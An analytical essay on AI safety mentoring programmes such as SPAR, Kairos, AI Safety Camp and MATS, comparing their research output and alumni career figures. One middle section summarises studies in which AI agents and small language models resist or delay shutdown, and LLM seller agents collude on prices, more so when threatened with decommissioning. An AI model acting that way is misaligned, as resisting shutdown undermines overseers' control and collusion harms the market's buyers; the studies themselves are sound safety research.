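A few months after the first round ended, BASIS listed only three public write-ups from about a dozen projects, though it said the list was incomplete. One, on using GPT-4 against misinformation, had been accepted to a student workshop at a computational linguistics conference.

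### From a posted project to a paper

For spring 2025, Elliott Thornley posted a project called "Using RL to train shutdownable agents" and took one mentee, Harry Garland, according to SPAR's Demo Day programme. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by rewarding what it does well. In a testimonial on SPAR's website, Garland calls SPAR the "foot in the door" that people need when moving into research.

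*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, by Cullen, Garland and colleagues, came out in April 2026, eleven months after Demo Day. It starts from the worry that an AI agent with a goal has a reason to resist being switched off. Thornley's proposed solution is to train agents that have no preference about when they are shut down but still work well in the time they have.

The team first tried this with simple agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to delay shutdown. Each agent plays the same grid 32 times, and its coins are worth less if it keeps choosing the same run length. To earn the most, it has to vary the length at random and collect as many coins as it can each time. The agents were then tested on new grids, where they were scored on how well they collected the coins available in the time they had chosen. They scored 11% higher than ordinary agents with one training algorithm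 and 18% higher with the other.

The team then trained two small language models in a similar way. Some test questions let a model accept lower-quality work in return for a better chance of running longer. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that the average probability of accepting this trade fell from 62% to 30% for one model and from 42% to 23% for the other. The training went too far with the second model, which became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its work. These are toy tasks, but other researchers discussed the results within about two months, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026).

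Garland is the second of six authors, four of whom were not on the SPAR team. In a footnote, they thank SPAR and the Future Impact Group for helping to start the project. Much of the work therefore probably happened outside SPAR.

Another project from that round was quicker, and SPAR contributed more to it. Andy Liu posted a project on collusion between AI agents in bargaining, and all five mentees became authors of the paper, which appeared in July 2025. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had AI buyers and sellers trade metal in a simulated market where the competitive price was $90. Sellers coordinated more when they could message each other. When a message from their "CEO" threatened to decommission sellers with poor profit margins, the average trade price rose from about $90.50 to $96.

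Agrawal and colleagues did all of this work as part of SPAR and published it at an ICML workshop. Workshops usually have lower standards for acceptance than the main conference, and SPAR does not specify whether its claims about ICML and NeurIPS refer to workshops or the main conferences.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) is about removing a step that rescales the numbers inside a language model. GPT-2, an older family of models, worked almost as well without it, and one common method for measuring what each part of a model contributes became exact. Two SPAR mentees, Luca Baroni and Galvin Khara, ran the experiments on how the removal affects such methods. Two people from MARS, a programme at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, did the training work. Both programmes can fairly count the paper, so adding their totals together would count it twice.

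The fall 2025 round also led to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether people and an AI model do better together than the model does alone. The result was mostly negative. On a broad set of questions, the combination was right 69.3% of the time and the model alone 68.9%. The paper has sixteen authors, so the author list is little guide to how much each person did.

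These papers are good evidence that mentees can do publishable work on a question someone else chose. They don't show how often this happens, because projects that produced nothing leave much less of a record.

### The 80 people Kairos found in full-time jobs

SPAR's website also has a testimonial from Greta, who got an offer for an AI safety role at Google during the programme and started as it ended. Greta felt that SPAR had "no doubt helped". It may have, but Greta must already have been a strong candidate to get the offer before the project was over.

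The broadest evidence on careers comes from Kairos, which in 2026 identified around 80 people who had taken full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes. Kairos gave its records of past participants to an AI agent, which searched for people now working full-time in AI safety. Staff then checked each person by hand and decided whether the employer worked on AI safety or policy.

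Kairos calls the estimate conservative and says its bar for employers was relatively high. The method also tends to undercount, because staff could remove people the agent had wrongly included but would not necessarily notice those it had missed. The count excludes PhD students and anyone doing safety research part-time.

The 80 come from all of Kairos's programmes, and Kairos has not said how many had been SPAR mentees, which is the main problem with using the figure to judge SPAR. Some may instead have run university AI safety groups with Kairos's support or attended its workshops. Someone who already runs such a group is probably more likely than a typical SPAR applicant to end up in the field.

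In a job advert from the same year, Kairos said it had trained more than 1,000 people, which would put the share in full-time roles at about 8%. This estimate is rough because the two numbers come from different documents and may not cover the same people, and "more than 1,000" may mean well over 1,000. If the 1,000 include the 400 or so mentees from spring 2026, most of whom had hardly had time to find a job, the share among the others could be as high as 13%.

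Kairos also believes that it was the main influence on a large fraction of the 80. Its reasons are that it reaches people early, many of them had done no other AI safety programme, and it surveys participants before and after its programmes. These are sensible reasons, but Kairos has not published the survey results, and it admits that it's hard to be sure what people would have done otherwise. Somebody keen enough to apply to SPAR might well have found another way into the field.

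The same problem affects its estimate that the most promising participants take five to nine months to have an impact. Kairos mostly attributes the speed to a stronger sense of urgency, with more people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. If so, people might be moving faster without the programmes having improved.

A few people have come back to SPAR as mentors. Simon Lermen co-wrote one of the first round's papers with the mentor Leon Lang, and by spring 2025 he was mentoring a SPAR project on the dangers of AI agents. Joel Christoph was a mentee on a project about economic risks that spring and a mentor a year later. Mentoring at SPAR is not a full-time job, so neither is necessarily among the 80.

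No survey of SPAR's alumni or independent evaluation of the programme seems to be public. An outside count of more than 600 alumni covered nine fellowships that can lead directly into a job, including MATS but not SPAR. SPAR appeared in the count only because some of them had also done SPAR, and thirteen had moved directly between SPAR and MATS.

### The study of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp has had more scrutiny. Its organisers paid the research firm Arb $10,000 for an evaluation, *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024). Both of Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the draft.

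The researchers looked up 101 people from three online editions of the camp. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting work that came out of their camp project. The researchers then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from every edition and got 24 replies, about a tenth of the total. Four people said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If it was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate is 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin trusted the tracking more and estimated, with 70% confidence, that the camp was pivotal for 5% to 10% of participants.

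They estimated the cost per new researcher at roughly $12,000 to $30,000, based on 100 participants a year. The lower figure assumes a $60,000 budget and a 5% success rate, and the higher one a $300,000 budget and a 10% rate. Other combinations range from $6,000 to $60,000. For comparison, they estimated that a year's grant for somebody retraining in AI safety costs $53,000.

The study met several objections:

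- Jan Kulveit argued that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate as one thing. Leech replied that the main estimate already used only the online editions, but agreed that it probably would not generalise.
- Ryan Kidd of MATS thought the study was wrong to compare the cost of producing a researcher with the cost of funding one, because mentors are scarcer than money.
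- Kidd also thought it should have counted the benefit to people who learn to lead research, and said that several MATS alumni credited AI Safety Camp and SPAR with this.
- Joel Becker objected to a calculation Holton had made in the comments, which put the camp's output at 333 years of research per million dollars. With a steeper discount for future work and no credit for engineers, Holton cut this to about 75.

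The last correction shows how much such estimates depend on assumptions about what happens long after a camp ends. The count of eight people depends less on those assumptions, though it still requires a judgement about why each person changed direction. It is the best available guide to what a part-time, online programme for newcomers might achieve, so it is more relevant to SPAR than anything MATS has published.

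### What MATS reports about its alumni

When recruiting for summer 2026, MATS reported that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and that about 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Its 446 fellows up to then had co-authored more than 150 papers, or about one paper for every three fellows. SPAR's 50 publications came from over 800 people, but about 300 of them were still in the middle of a round, so it had about one publication for every ten people who had finished. The gap isn't surprising, since MATS fellows work full-time and many stay for months longer.

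MATS did not explain in the announcement where the 80% came from, but its earlier survey, in 2024, found something similar. Of the 72 alumni of its first four programmes who replied, 78% were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% in independent research. Kairos's count of jobs would probably leave out independent research.

The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, and people with good news may be more willing to answer. If nobody who ignored the survey worked on alignment, the true figure would be 36%. That is surely too low, but it shows how far the missing answers could lower the figure.

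MATS (2026) analysed a later survey with 123 respondents. It warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part, and treated the results as an upper bound. The analysis is also inconsistent, because its table implies that about 95% of respondents worked at AI safety organisations, while the text below it gives 50% to 80% or more. The survey is more useful on how MATS had helped. Respondents most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21).

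SPAR mentees can get all of these, but probably less of each. In the 2024 survey, 82% of MATS alumni said other fellows were a large part of the program's value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. The least helpful mentors tended to have little time or little mentoring experience. Both problems are more common at SPAR, where people also rarely meet in person.

### Why 8%, 7.9% and 80% can't be compared

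| | Kairos | AI Safety Camp | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | About 8% | 7.9% | About 80% |
| Who took part | Mostly newcomers, across several programmes | Mostly newcomers, in three online camps | Fellows, many with research experience |
| What counts | A full-time job at a core AI safety organisation | A plausible change of career because of the camp | Working in AI safety or security |
| Source | Kairos's search and manual checks | Holton and Yagudin's tracking of 101 people | MATS's own report, with no method given |

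The first two figures are almost the same by coincidence. Kairos counted everybody it found in a suitable job, including people who would have got one anyway. Holton and Yagudin tried to leave such people out, but they would not have counted a policy researcher who never published.

An organiser could honestly quote very different success rates for the same programme, depending on how they define success. At AI Safety Camp, 71% of survey respondents worked on AI safety or had a side project in it. Of the 101 people the researchers tracked, 48 had published something on AI or AI safety, 21 had first done so after the camp, and eight had plausibly changed career because of it.

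MATS also starts with people who are much closer to a job in the field. It accepts far fewer applicants than SPAR, and Kidd described many of those it rejects as very proficient researchers or engineers. A high proportion of its fellows would probably have worked in AI safety without it. Kidd accepts this, and says much of MATS's value is in getting people into the field sooner, which a count of career changes doesn't measure.

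A programme's counterfactual effect is its success rate minus the share of participants who would have succeeded anyway. If that share were, for illustration, 70% for MATS and 2% for Kairos, MATS would have raised the rate by 10 percentage points (from 70% to 80%) and Kairos by 6 (from 2% to 8%). With 446 MATS fellows and 1,000 Kairos participants, that is about 45 extra people for MATS and 60 for Kairos, despite Kairos's much lower success rate. The real shares are unknown, and small changes to them would reverse the order.

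SPAR could get a better estimate of its effect by following up applicants who only just missed a place. Some mentors have more strong candidates than they can take, and they could choose at random between the last two. A couple of years later, SPAR would check how many people in each group worked in the field. To reliably tell a success rate of 8% from one of 4%, it would need about 550 people in each group, or four rounds the size of spring 2026 if each project supplied one such pair. Some of the people who lost the draw would get into another programme, which would make SPAR's effect look smaller.

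Many people go through several programmes, so it is hard to say which one led to their later work. Jacques Thibodeau, commenting on the AI Safety Camp study, described starting out at the camp, then attending MATS twice and living on a research grant. By spring 2025, Thibodeau was mentoring a SPAR project. AI Safety Camp and MATS both list the founding of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, among their alumni's achievements. Kairos is now piloting a shared database of programme participants, which could make these overlaps easier to trace.

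### Trainees who end up advancing AI

Some trainees go on to work on AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful. In the 2024 survey, one respondent (1.4%) did such work, and two more alumni who did replied too late to be counted. MATS reported that two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage of building a language model, and that one of them also worked on alignment. The third worked on start-ups meant to boost AI safety. A quick estimate based on the outside count of more than 600 alumni was that 4.5% worked at frontier AI companies but not on a safety team.

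There is no such figure for SPAR. Kairos only looked for people at organisations it approves of, so the 80 would omit a former mentee who now trains larger models, as well as one who returned to an unrelated career. The university group organiser who defended Kairos on LessWrong against this worry added that it helps participants think through questions such as whether to work on safety at an AI company. The person who raised the worry wanted a programme that goes further and encourages people to leave jobs where they are making things worse, and doubted that the field had a good record of doing that.
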